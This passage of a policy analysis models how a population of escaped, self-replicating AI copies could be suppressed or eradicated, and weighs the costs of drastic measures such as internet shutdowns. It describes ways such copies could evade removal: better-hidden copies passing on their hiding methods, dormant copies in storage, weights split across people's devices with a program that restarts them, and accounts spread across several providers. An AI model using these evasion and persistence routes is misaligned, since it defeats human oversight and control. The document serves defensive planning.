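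When R is above 1, the solution is q = d/b, or 1/R. If n copies have independent fates, the chance that they all die out is (1/R)ⁿ.

| R | 1 copy | 3 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 75% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 30% | 1.7% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With R = 1.5, a lone copy has a 67% chance of dying out, while a group of ten has less than 2%. A quick response to a new escape could therefore succeed even if defenders can't yet remove copies fast enough to stop a larger population. The defenders' odds are better still if a few copies do most of the spreading, since a typical copy then leaves no successors.

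The same arithmetic applies to repeated escapes. If ten single copies escape separately and R is 1.5 for each, the chance that at least one line survives is again more than 98%. Several escapes could fail unnoticed before one succeeded, so we can infer little about how many populations have started from the fact that none is known.

### The last copies

When R is below 1, the population shrinks by a constant percentage per day. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.2, 10,000 copies fall to about one after

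ln(10,000)/(0.2 − 0.1) ≈ 92 days

Removing the last 100 copies takes as long as removing the first 9,900. The end date also depends on chance. In nine cases out of ten, the last copy would disappear between day 74 and day 115, and defenders wouldn't know which day it happened.

This schedule holds only if the last copies are as easy to remove as the first. They probably won't be, because defenders find the conspicuous ones sooner. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies are better hidden, so that defenders remove only 5% of them a day, and that they pass their hiding methods on to new copies. While the other 9,900 disappear, the hidden group doubles every two weeks. By day 92 it has grown to almost 10,000, so the population is back to about its original size and all of it is hard to find.

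Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long some infections can survive a clean-up. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Security companies and domain registries took over the web addresses that infected computers contacted for instructions, and the criminals behind the worm later abandoned the botnet. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records from those addresses to measure the clean-up in 62 countries.

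After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. The number fell by 37% a year in the median country, and across countries the annual decline ranged from 23% to more than 50%. At 37% a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Countries with national centres that helped people clean their computers, such as Germany and Japan, did no better against Conficker than other countries. Asghari and colleagues found that the German and Dutch centres had sent Conficker data to internet providers, which may have judged a botnet without an operator too harmless to act on. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were soon infected again. Finland, which had had a notification system since 2005, kept infections consistently low.

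In many countries, Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. People with infected computers were apparently less likely than others to replace them. Ordinary replacement is therefore slowest for the machines that are still infected late in a clean-up.

An active AI copy should be easier to clear than Conficker, because few owners would let a stranger use an expensive GPU for six years. But once the damage stops, people could feel as little urgency about removing a rogue population's last copies as they did about removing Conficker. Those copies could also be stored inactive on computers, using no GPU.

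### Stored copies and public weights

Suppose defenders keep b at 0.1 and d at 0.2, but 1,000 dormant copies remain in storage, and each wakes about once in 1,000 days. One copy then wakes per day on average. The active population would otherwise shrink by 10% a day, but with these arrivals it settles at ten copies instead of growing or disappearing, because a 10% loss from ten copies is also one copy a day.

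They could not safely relax. If budget cuts let R rise to 1.5, each waking copy would have a one-in-three chance of starting a lasting population. With one copy waking per day, a lasting population would start in about three days on average.

The reservoir of stored copies also might not empty, because running a program doesn't delete its files and an active copy could put new ones into storage. If each stored copy disappeared once it started running, half would be gone in just under two years. Without that loss, defenders would have to find the files or keep R below 1 for as long as the storage devices last.

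In one run of a small-scale simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single poisoned document kept infecting new readers over 41 steps and directly or indirectly caused 22 of the run's 30 infections. In other cases, the spread stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the documents were still in circulation. Resetting an assistant's memory didn't protect it from the next poisoned document.

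Gruetzemacher describes a more deliberate version. Before governments contain it, a rogue AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's devices. It leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When reports suggest governments are lifting restrictions, the program restarts the model across the devices with a prewritten prompt. The AI would then know how the first attempt to remove it had worked.

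Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running this way might be extremely slow. Splitting the weights also makes them fragile. Suppose the AI divides a model into 1,000 pieces and stores each piece on five devices. If owners happened to wipe a quarter of the devices, there would be about a 60% chance of losing every copy of at least one piece, and the model might not run without it. Error-correcting codes, which many storage systems use, could protect against much larger losses. Still, a complete model on a single forgotten drive would be simpler and would need no network to reassemble it.

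A population that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need to hide its weights, because anyone can download them again. If defenders shut down every copy, they would destroy the agents' accounts, savings and records of past work, but not the model. A text file with the agents' instructions and passwords might be enough to continue the old population, and almost anyone could start a new one. Deleting the public weights would mean taking a legal product away from its users, and most countries have no law for that.

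Eradication matters more when few copies of the weights exist, as might be the case in the first days after a leading developer's closed model escaped. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that in the Hugging Face incident, somebody could have found the machines holding the weights and unplugged them as a last resort. Even there, OpenAI missed a stray checkpoint until July 29, although it had only its own computers to search.

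### Why nobody could confirm that the last copy is gone

A single surviving copy proves that the population has not been eradicated, but a search that finds none may have missed some. Repeating the search helps only if it can reach the places where copies might be.

Suppose that after a large campaign there is a 50% chance that no copies are left, a 40% chance that some survive where a search could find them, and a 10% chance that they survive only where nobody can look, such as offline drives or the networks of a hostile state. Each month's search has a 30% chance of finding any reachable copies. After a year without a discovery, the chance that copies survive falls from 50% to about 17%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unreachable places, so another ten years of the same searches would not bring it below one in six.

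The World Health Organization could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980, less than three years after the last natural case, because the virus infected only people, usually caused a visible rash, and couldn't remain silently in a patient for years. A rogue copy can do paid work unnoticed or remain in storage indefinitely. Smallpox also shows the danger of stored samples. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked in the building.

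Investigators would also have trouble telling where a newly found copy came from. A copy of a popular open-weight model might be a survivor of the old population, a criminal's new release or an agent that its owner had forgotten. A known wallet key or a record of earlier contacts would link it to the old population, but a careful copy could have deleted both.

Defenders would have to decide how much doubt they could accept about whether the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher proposes that data centres restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and return to normal only once someone has verified that the threat is gone. He says that replacing all the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence. He also expects a surviving AI to keep quiet, which would tempt defenders to restore everything too soon.

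### The case that a population would be permanent

*Demons in the Walls* (Welborn, 2026) reproduces a post by the AI researcher Joshua Achiam, who argues that rogue AIs will be a lasting part of the internet. Achiam thinks current near-frontier models could plausibly survive on a rented server by doing freelance jobs. He wouldn't be surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed, though he doubts they would last long without people's help. He expects many within a few years, and he calls relying purely on containment or alignment "a kind of wishful thinking".

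One of his reasons is that a rogue agent need not be a single model. It could buy replies from several companies' models through short-lived accounts, so each company would see only a fraction of its activity. If the agent lost access to one model, it could replace it with another. It would also be easy to store, since it would consist mainly of instructions, records and passwords.

Some fictional scenarios of rogue replication assume that complete removal would require shutting down most of the world's data centres. Few governments would consider a measure that broad. Switching off all the world's AI chips to stop a thousand copies of the larger Palisade model would idle about 7,500 chips for every one that the copies were using.

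The claim is also wrong about what removal requires. If defenders can tell copies from honest customers and reach them quickly enough, R falls below 1 with the data centres still open. If they can't, closing the data centres still leaves copies on hacked office servers, gaming computers and disks. A shutdown could give investigators more time when a population is growing faster than they can trace it, but they would still have to search for the remaining copies.

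The stronger argument for permanence is that defenders have to succeed everywhere. A country that won't cooperate, a reservoir that refills itself or a small group of well-hidden copies can each keep a population going after the rest is gone. The Mozi and Conficker botnets both survived large clean-up efforts, even though they couldn't devise new ways to hide, as a rogue AI might.

### The case that it would wear down

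A rogue population has running costs that Mozi and Conficker did not have, and it has to compete. Achiam expects rogue AIs to be much less catastrophic than people predict, partly because they would compete for resources with AIs that serve human interests. A rogue agent would lose its customers if its work were worse than a legal service's or no cheaper.

In the earlier example of a copy that rents its machine, freezing a quarter of its income cut R from 2 to 1. Losing that quarter to better agents would also cut R to 1, without any extra work by defenders.

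But competition also lowers the price of computing. If the rent and the starting cost also fell by a quarter, R would return to 2. Copies could also switch to a newer model, since open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. Obsolescence is a serious problem for a population tied to one stolen model, but much less so if the population can upgrade. It may not matter to copies that pay no rent, as Mozi's continued spread through old security flaws suggests.

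Better defences could have a more lasting effect, because they reduce the number of machines a copy can use. If owners protect a share p of the suitable machines, the endemic level becomes

I* = N(1 − p − 1/R)

With 10,000 machines and R = 2, the level falls from 5,000 to 2,000 when owners protect 30% of them, and to zero at 50%. Unlike removals, this protection lasts unless new flaws appear or unprotected machines join the network. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker reached much higher peaks in countries with more unlicensed software, whose users often switch off updates. They recommend delivering automatic updates to every machine, including those with unlicensed software.

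Achiam also suggests that rogue AIs might change abruptly from one state to another, as matter does in a phase transition, rather than evolve slowly. The SIS model has a threshold of this kind. With 10,000 suitable machines, a population dies out when R is 0.95 but settles at 2,000 copies when R is 1.25. A new open-weight model or a cheaper graphics card could cause that change, and a widely installed security update could reverse it. Forecasts that the population will inevitably persist or fade are therefore hard to justify.

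A population becomes permanent when defenders can no longer keep R below 1 everywhere copies run, or can't keep it there until the stored copies are gone. No particular size marks this point. A population above the critical size N* outgrows a team of fixed capacity, but governments can enlarge the team. Fifty thousand copies in American data centres might be easier to eradicate than 300 in a country that protects them, especially if those 300 can earn money, adopt new models and store backups.

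A permanent population could still be small. Ten copies that do freelance work and restart from storage now and then would be a nuisance for investigators, like old computer viruses that still circulate. They would become a greater danger if they gained access to a much stronger model.

### Suppression or a final push

Once defenders have reduced a population to a low level, they can keep suppressing it or put more resources into trying to eradicate it. In the SIS model, eradication takes only slightly more effort than suppression. In the earlier table, holding the population at 100 copies takes a removal rate of 9.9% a day, and any rate above 10% eventually eliminates it. Most of the extra effort comes from work the model leaves out, such as searching offline storage, paying reluctant countries to cooperate and disconnecting machines that belong to innocent owners.

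Suppose suppression costs $20 million a year, including the damage the remaining copies do. After a successful eradication campaign, governments would still spend $5 million a year watching for survivors, so they would save $15 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, saving that every year forever is worth $300 million today. It would therefore be worth spending up to $240 million on a campaign with an 80% chance of success, and up to $60 million on one with a 20% chance.

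Eradication is worth less if new populations keep appearing. If criminals release a new one every two years on average, eradicating the old one saves $15 million a year for only about two years. That is worth about $27 million, so even an 80% chance of success would justify spending only about $22 million. These amounts are assumptions, but the two cases would still differ with other figures. A final push makes most sense against an escaped closed model whose weights nobody else has. Against agents built on public weights, the money would probably do more good if spent on permanent monitoring and faster patching, which also work against the next population.

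Suppression has its own risk, because governments have to keep paying for it even when the population appears to be under control. If removals stopped while 100 copies were running, the population in the example would occupy half of the 10,000 machines after 46 days.

A failed eradication attempt can also make the next one harder. The survivors would mostly be copies the search methods couldn't find, and any descendants that inherited their behavior would be just as hard to detect. Defenders would therefore do better to prepare for one thorough attempt, first securing access to records and reaching agreements with other countries, than to make several partial ones. If a model has only just escaped, though, defenders who take time to prepare could miss the brief period when only a few copies exist.

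## Drastic measures, their costs and public tolerance

If defenders miss that brief period and ordinary removals can't keep up, a government could try to switch off the systems a rogue AI population runs on. No government has done this, so the evidence on whether it would work comes from technical analysis and crisis exercises. The evidence on how much damage it would do comes from outages with other causes.

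### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures by how much they disrupt infrastructure that other people need:

| Class | Steps against an AI that resists | Automatic steps for accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI to hunt the rogue | Kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Closing cloud regions, cutting or dividing networks | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network splits |
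| 2 | Cutting power and industrial production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. A Class 2 shutdown could affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, so it is reserved for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

When an AI resists, officials escalate one step at a time and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Accidents call for circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash, which trip automatically and reset quickly. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. A trigger that checks conditions every hour and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would go off by mistake about every 14 months.

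He also expects the response to jump from one data centre to a far broader set of targets, since a population that has left its first site has probably spread to more than two or three others. The cheap measures therefore work mainly in the first days. Closing cloud regions would also miss copies on office servers and gaming computers.

Cutting the power would black out homes and small clinics at once but shut down those machines only later, because most large data centres have diesel generators with a day or more of fuel. A government that can make a data centre turn off its generators can also order it to switch off the computers, with much less harm to everyone else.

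### Shutting down the global internet

Vermeer examined whether the United States could shut down the internet worldwide, on its own and at short notice, to stop an AI that threatened human survival. He considered three methods.

The first measure is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of separate networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest "backbone" networks withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of almost all of these networks at the same time, but most of the companies that run them are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI could also find routes through smaller networks.

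The second method attacks the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this method may be easier. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the records saved on other servers had expired. However, people need names far more than software does, and an agent that had saved the numerical addresses of its other copies could still reach them.

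The third method is to disconnect the cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and disabling the 10–20 busiest exchange points along with key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting the rest would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Satellites, connections within each country and the private networks of large technology companies would still work. Vermeer concludes that a complete physical shutdown is impossible on any useful timescale.

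All three methods would contain the population without removing it, and defenders would have to hunt the remaining copies without using the internet. Whether they can do this could decide if a shutdown is worthwhile. Suppose a shutdown stops all new copies for a week. If defenders can still remove 15% of the remaining copies each day, about a third of the population is left at the end. If the shutdown also stops their work, the population is as large as before and starts growing again when the network returns.

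Iran's internet shutdown suggests that even a determined government leaves gaps. The shutdown lasted from February 28 to May 26, 2026, and for most of that time traffic was around 1% of normal. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the authorities seem to have filtered traffic instead of withdrawing routes, and they let selected users reach approved sites through "whitelists" and special SIM cards. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20% of normal at the start to more than 75% by the end. The data don't show who was making the payments. But a payment takes very little traffic, so a rogue copy on an exempt network could probably have kept paying its bills, though moving 119 gigabytes of weights to a new machine would have been much harder.

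Iran could do this because its international traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways, but satellite terminals bypass them. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that a deputy communications minister said in September that the government would have to cut the electricity instead if Starlink spread widely. Digital Impact Lab interprets the statement mainly as an attempt to deter people from buying terminals, since a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, and terminals with batteries might stay online.

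### High-altitude nuclear pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and electronics below. Vermeer considers this kind of attack because few other measures would let one country damage computers over such large areas so quickly.

The relevant part of the pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor. The weapon must explode less than 100 kilometres up to reach that strength on the ground. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations would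 also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover before it can produce another full pulse.

Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and concrete and brick also weaken it. Large data centres often have thick walls and few windows, so they may be better protected than the homes around them. Long cables pick up the most energy, so the power grid is more vulnerable than the computers. An unplugged disk would be among the safest places for a dormant copy.

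The greater danger is nuclear war. Dozens of American warheads exploding over other countries would look like a first strike to their governments, which might retaliate before anyone could explain. Vermeer says the pulses would make sense only if they hurt the AI more than they hurt humanity's ability to fight it, and he doubts that all the necessary conditions could be met at once. It is hard to imagine any case for using them against a few thousand copies that do freelance work and break into servers.

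### What real outages have cost

Governments regularly shut down national internet services to suppress protests, control elections or stop cheating in exams. *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026), published by the VPN review site Top10VPN, covers more than 120,000 hours of disruption in 28 countries and finds that the cost rose 156% in a year. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports Top10VPN's estimate that shutdowns in January 2026 cost Uganda $3.8 million a day and Iran $37.4 million a day. An Iranian business figure thought the true cost, including indirect losses, was about twice as high.

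Accidental outages indicate what narrower measures might cost. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. On October 20, 2025, a fault in one Amazon cloud region in Virginia disrupted thousands of services for about 15 hours. Parametrix estimated that this cost US companies $500–650 million.

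| Event | What stopped | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, January 2026 | National internet | 101 hours | $16 million |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | National internet | 88 days | $3.3 billion, at the January daily rate |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Services in one cloud region | 15 hours | $500–650 million |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion |
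| Spain, April 2025 | Electricity | Up to 16 hours | €1.6 billion |

The figures come from different methods and omit different things, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The figure for Spain is an early estimate by the country's main employers' federation. Reports also linked at least seven deaths to the blackout there, including people poisoned by generator fumes. The blackout took down much of the internet too, which Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* cites as proof of how much the network relies on a stable grid.

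A shutdown costs more where people do more online. Statista's *Internet Shutdowns Have Massive Economic Consequences*, from around 2019, cites estimates from a calculator by the monitoring group NetBlocks that a day without any network would cost Iran $61 million and the United States $7.3 billion, or about 70 cents per Iranian and $22 per American. The United States makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so a worldwide shutdown that cost the same share of output would come to about $29 billion a day, or $200 billion a week. Dario Amodei, warning about a swarm that takes over the internet, put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A week or two of shutdown could cost about as much as the attack it was meant to stop.

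Shutting systems down is also much quicker than restoring them. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and the number online took ten days to get back to 99% of normal. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* reports that traffic in Iran returned to 40% of its earlier level when the shutdown ended, peaked at 90%, then settled at about 59%. That was close to the level in February, between the year's two shutdowns, so part of the loss dates from the first one.

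### How dependence on AI raises the price

Closing AI data centres would once have inconvenienced mainly researchers and people who used chatbots for fun. The cost grows as more work relies on them. If 30 million workers in a country each save half an hour a day with AI, and an hour of their work is worth $40, switching the AI off costs $600 million a day. If AI also does all the work that 2 million people used to do in eight-hour days, and nobody can take it over at short notice, that adds another $640 million a day, although far fewer jobs are involved.

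These numbers are assumed, but they show why the kind of dependence matters. Someone who uses AI to work faster can go back to working slowly, but a company that has closed its call centre or let its programmers go can't quickly replace them. Gruetzemacher treats extreme dependence as itself a form of lost control, which he calls "slow capture". People lose the skills to run things themselves and may become unable to agree on switching the AI off.

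If a government closed the large data centres, it would also stop the AI tools that defenders use to search activity records for rogue copies, while copies on gaming computers kept running. A shutdown plan would have to keep some data centres open for these tools and make sure no rogue copies were running in them.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

The best evidence on what officials might choose comes from four crisis exercises that RAND ran in spring 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each exercise, 11 to 14 people played the US president's top security advisers for two hours. The players included current and former officials, some of them very senior, and researchers from RAND and elsewhere.

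The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

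In the first round, the preferred response depended on whom the players blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The first and third of these are incompatible, because a government can't mobilise against China while asking for its help. If it guessed wrong, it could start a war and would lose the partner that mattered most for removing the copies. Attribution was slow in the one comparable real case. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, 2026, about nine days after it began.

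Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these steps fall into Gruetzemacher's two lower classes.

In all four exercises, players also wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure to protect it, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to unplug them safely, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second round they wanted to strike back at the AI, and their proposals ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible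 by then.

That pessimism is weak evidence about smaller outbreaks, because the designers had already given the AI control of factories and infrastructure worldwide. Four short games with invited players also aren't enough to predict what a real government would do. The uncertainty about blame is more likely to carry over to a real outbreak, because investigators would face the same problem and wouldn't be told the answer in round two, as the players were.

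### Acting on a false alarm or waiting

Officials who suspect an outbreak can act at once or wait until investigators confirm it. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of the measure and D the extra damage if they wait. Acting at once wastes C when the alarm is false, and waiting costs D when it is real. If they would take the measure anyway after confirmation, acting at once is better when

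(1 − p) × C < p × D

Suppose waiting a day for confirmation would add $1 billion of damage. The table uses the outage costs above, plus an assumed $10 million for isolating one data centre.

| Measure | Cost | How likely the alarm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one data centre | $10 million | 1% |
| Close a large cloud region for 15 hours | $600 million | 38% |
| Cut off the US internet for a day | $7.3 billion | 88% |

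Officials should isolate a suspicious data centre on a weak signal, but should be close to certain before they interfere with the national network. If the AI population doubles monthly, it grows by only about 2% in a day, so waiting a day does little harm and it is nearly always better to investigate first. But if it doubles daily, officials who wait a day will face a population twice as large.

Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, under which a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. The total damage under this rule is never more than twice what it would have been with perfect hindsight, as long as a shutdown ends the incident's damage at once and causes the same damage whenever it starts. Neither condition is likely to hold against a growing population, because later shutdowns have to be broader and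 last longer, and some copies will have moved out of reach. Officials would do better to compare the damage from a shutdown with the damage they expect from the incident than with the damage they have already seen.

False alarms also make later shutdowns harder, which the formula leaves out. If a government cuts off a cloud region and finds nothing, companies and voters will be less willing to accept the next shutdown, and officials will be slower to order one. An adversary who learned what triggers a shutdown could also cause one on purpose.

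### How long the public would put up with it

Polls show strong support for caution about AI. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A Future of Life Institute poll published in October 2025 found that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 75% of British adults wanted a law against building AI systems that can escape their environment.

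Two of these polls came from groups that campaign for restrictions, and all three were about rules for developing AI. People who want companies to slow down may not be willing to lose their bank's website for a week. The polls are therefore stronger evidence that voters would forgive a government for closing an AI laboratory than that they would tolerate a Class 1 shutdown.

The Covid-19 lockdowns are a closer test of tolerance for real hardship. YouGov found that 93% of Britons supported the first lockdown in March 2020, and 85% still supported a new one in January 2021. Behaviour changed sooner than opinion, as a study of 14 countries by Petherick and colleagues found that people kept less distance as 2020 went on, while mask-wearing, which takes little effort, increased. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio compared 152 countries and found that strict lockdowns did noticeably less to reduce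 deaths after about four months.

The public would probably tolerate an internet shutdown for nowhere near four months. Pandemic lockdowns were bearable partly because people could work, shop and see their families online. People could also see from the full hospitals why the measures were necessary. They would have much less reason to make sacrifices to stop a rogue population that mostly does freelance work and steals computing power. Americans accepted the closure of their entire airspace after the September 11 attacks, but the danger was obvious and the first flights resumed within two days.

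A shutdown that lasted until eradication would take much longer than that. Even if it prevented every new copy and defenders removed 20% of the remaining copies each day, 10,000 copies would take about 41 days to fall to one, assuming the last were as easy to find as the first. At $7.3 billion a day, that would cost the United States about $299 billion. More realistically, governments could shut the network down for a few days to break up a population's communications or save evidence, then continue the removals with the network back on.

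Iran kept its network off for 88 days, but this is better evidence of what a government can impose than of what the public will accept. Iranians spent heavily on VPNs to get around the restrictions. Digital Impact Lab reviewed 7,360 posts about the internet in Iran and found users asking why some institutions had stayed online if the shutdown was a security necessity for everyone. Some of those posts looked coordinated, so they are weak evidence of general opinion. Still, any government would face the same difficulty, because hospitals and emergency services need exemptions. Each exemption gives people without one a grievance and gives copies of the AI a possible route to spread.

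Democracies would also have to explain why they were using internet shutdowns, which they condemn elsewhere. The Internet Society (2026) points out that shutdowns can endanger people's health and safety, and that in 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruptions of internet access that violate human rights law. A short shutdown with a published reason, a fixed end date and a court's approval would be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

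### Making shutdowns cheaper in advance

Governments can prepare in advance so that drastic measures do less harm. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment and would start with food supplies, medicines and backup power. He argues that leaders are more likely to act in time if they know the country can cope. If the damage from rogue AIs doubles every week and a government follows his rule, a shutdown that does a tenth as much harm becomes justified more than three weeks earlier, when there are a tenth as many copies to remove.

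Preparation can pay for itself even if it doesn't change the timing. Suppose backup systems cost $2 billion a year and would cut the cost of a major shutdown from $50 billion to $10 billion. They are worth having if the chance of such a shutdown is above 5% a year. That figure can include shutdowns caused by storms, cyberattacks and faulty updates, because being able to work offline for three days helps a hospital whatever the cause.

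RAND's players asked for several of the same things, including backups for finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue AI couldn't intercept. They also wanted plans for shutting down particular systems, so that nobody would have to choose between doing nothing and switching everything off. Such targeted shutdowns may prevent more disruption than backups do, because a government that can isolate one cloud customer's machines doesn't need to close the whole cloud region.

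Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines so that they would still work if the software was compromised. Players in two exercises also raised concerns about security and civil rights. An intruder who gained control of a national switch could cause an outage even if there were no rogue AI. A government could use the switch against protesters, as Iran's government did with its control of the gateways. Dividing the authority to use it among several people, requiring physical access and making every use public would reduce both dangers but would slow the response.
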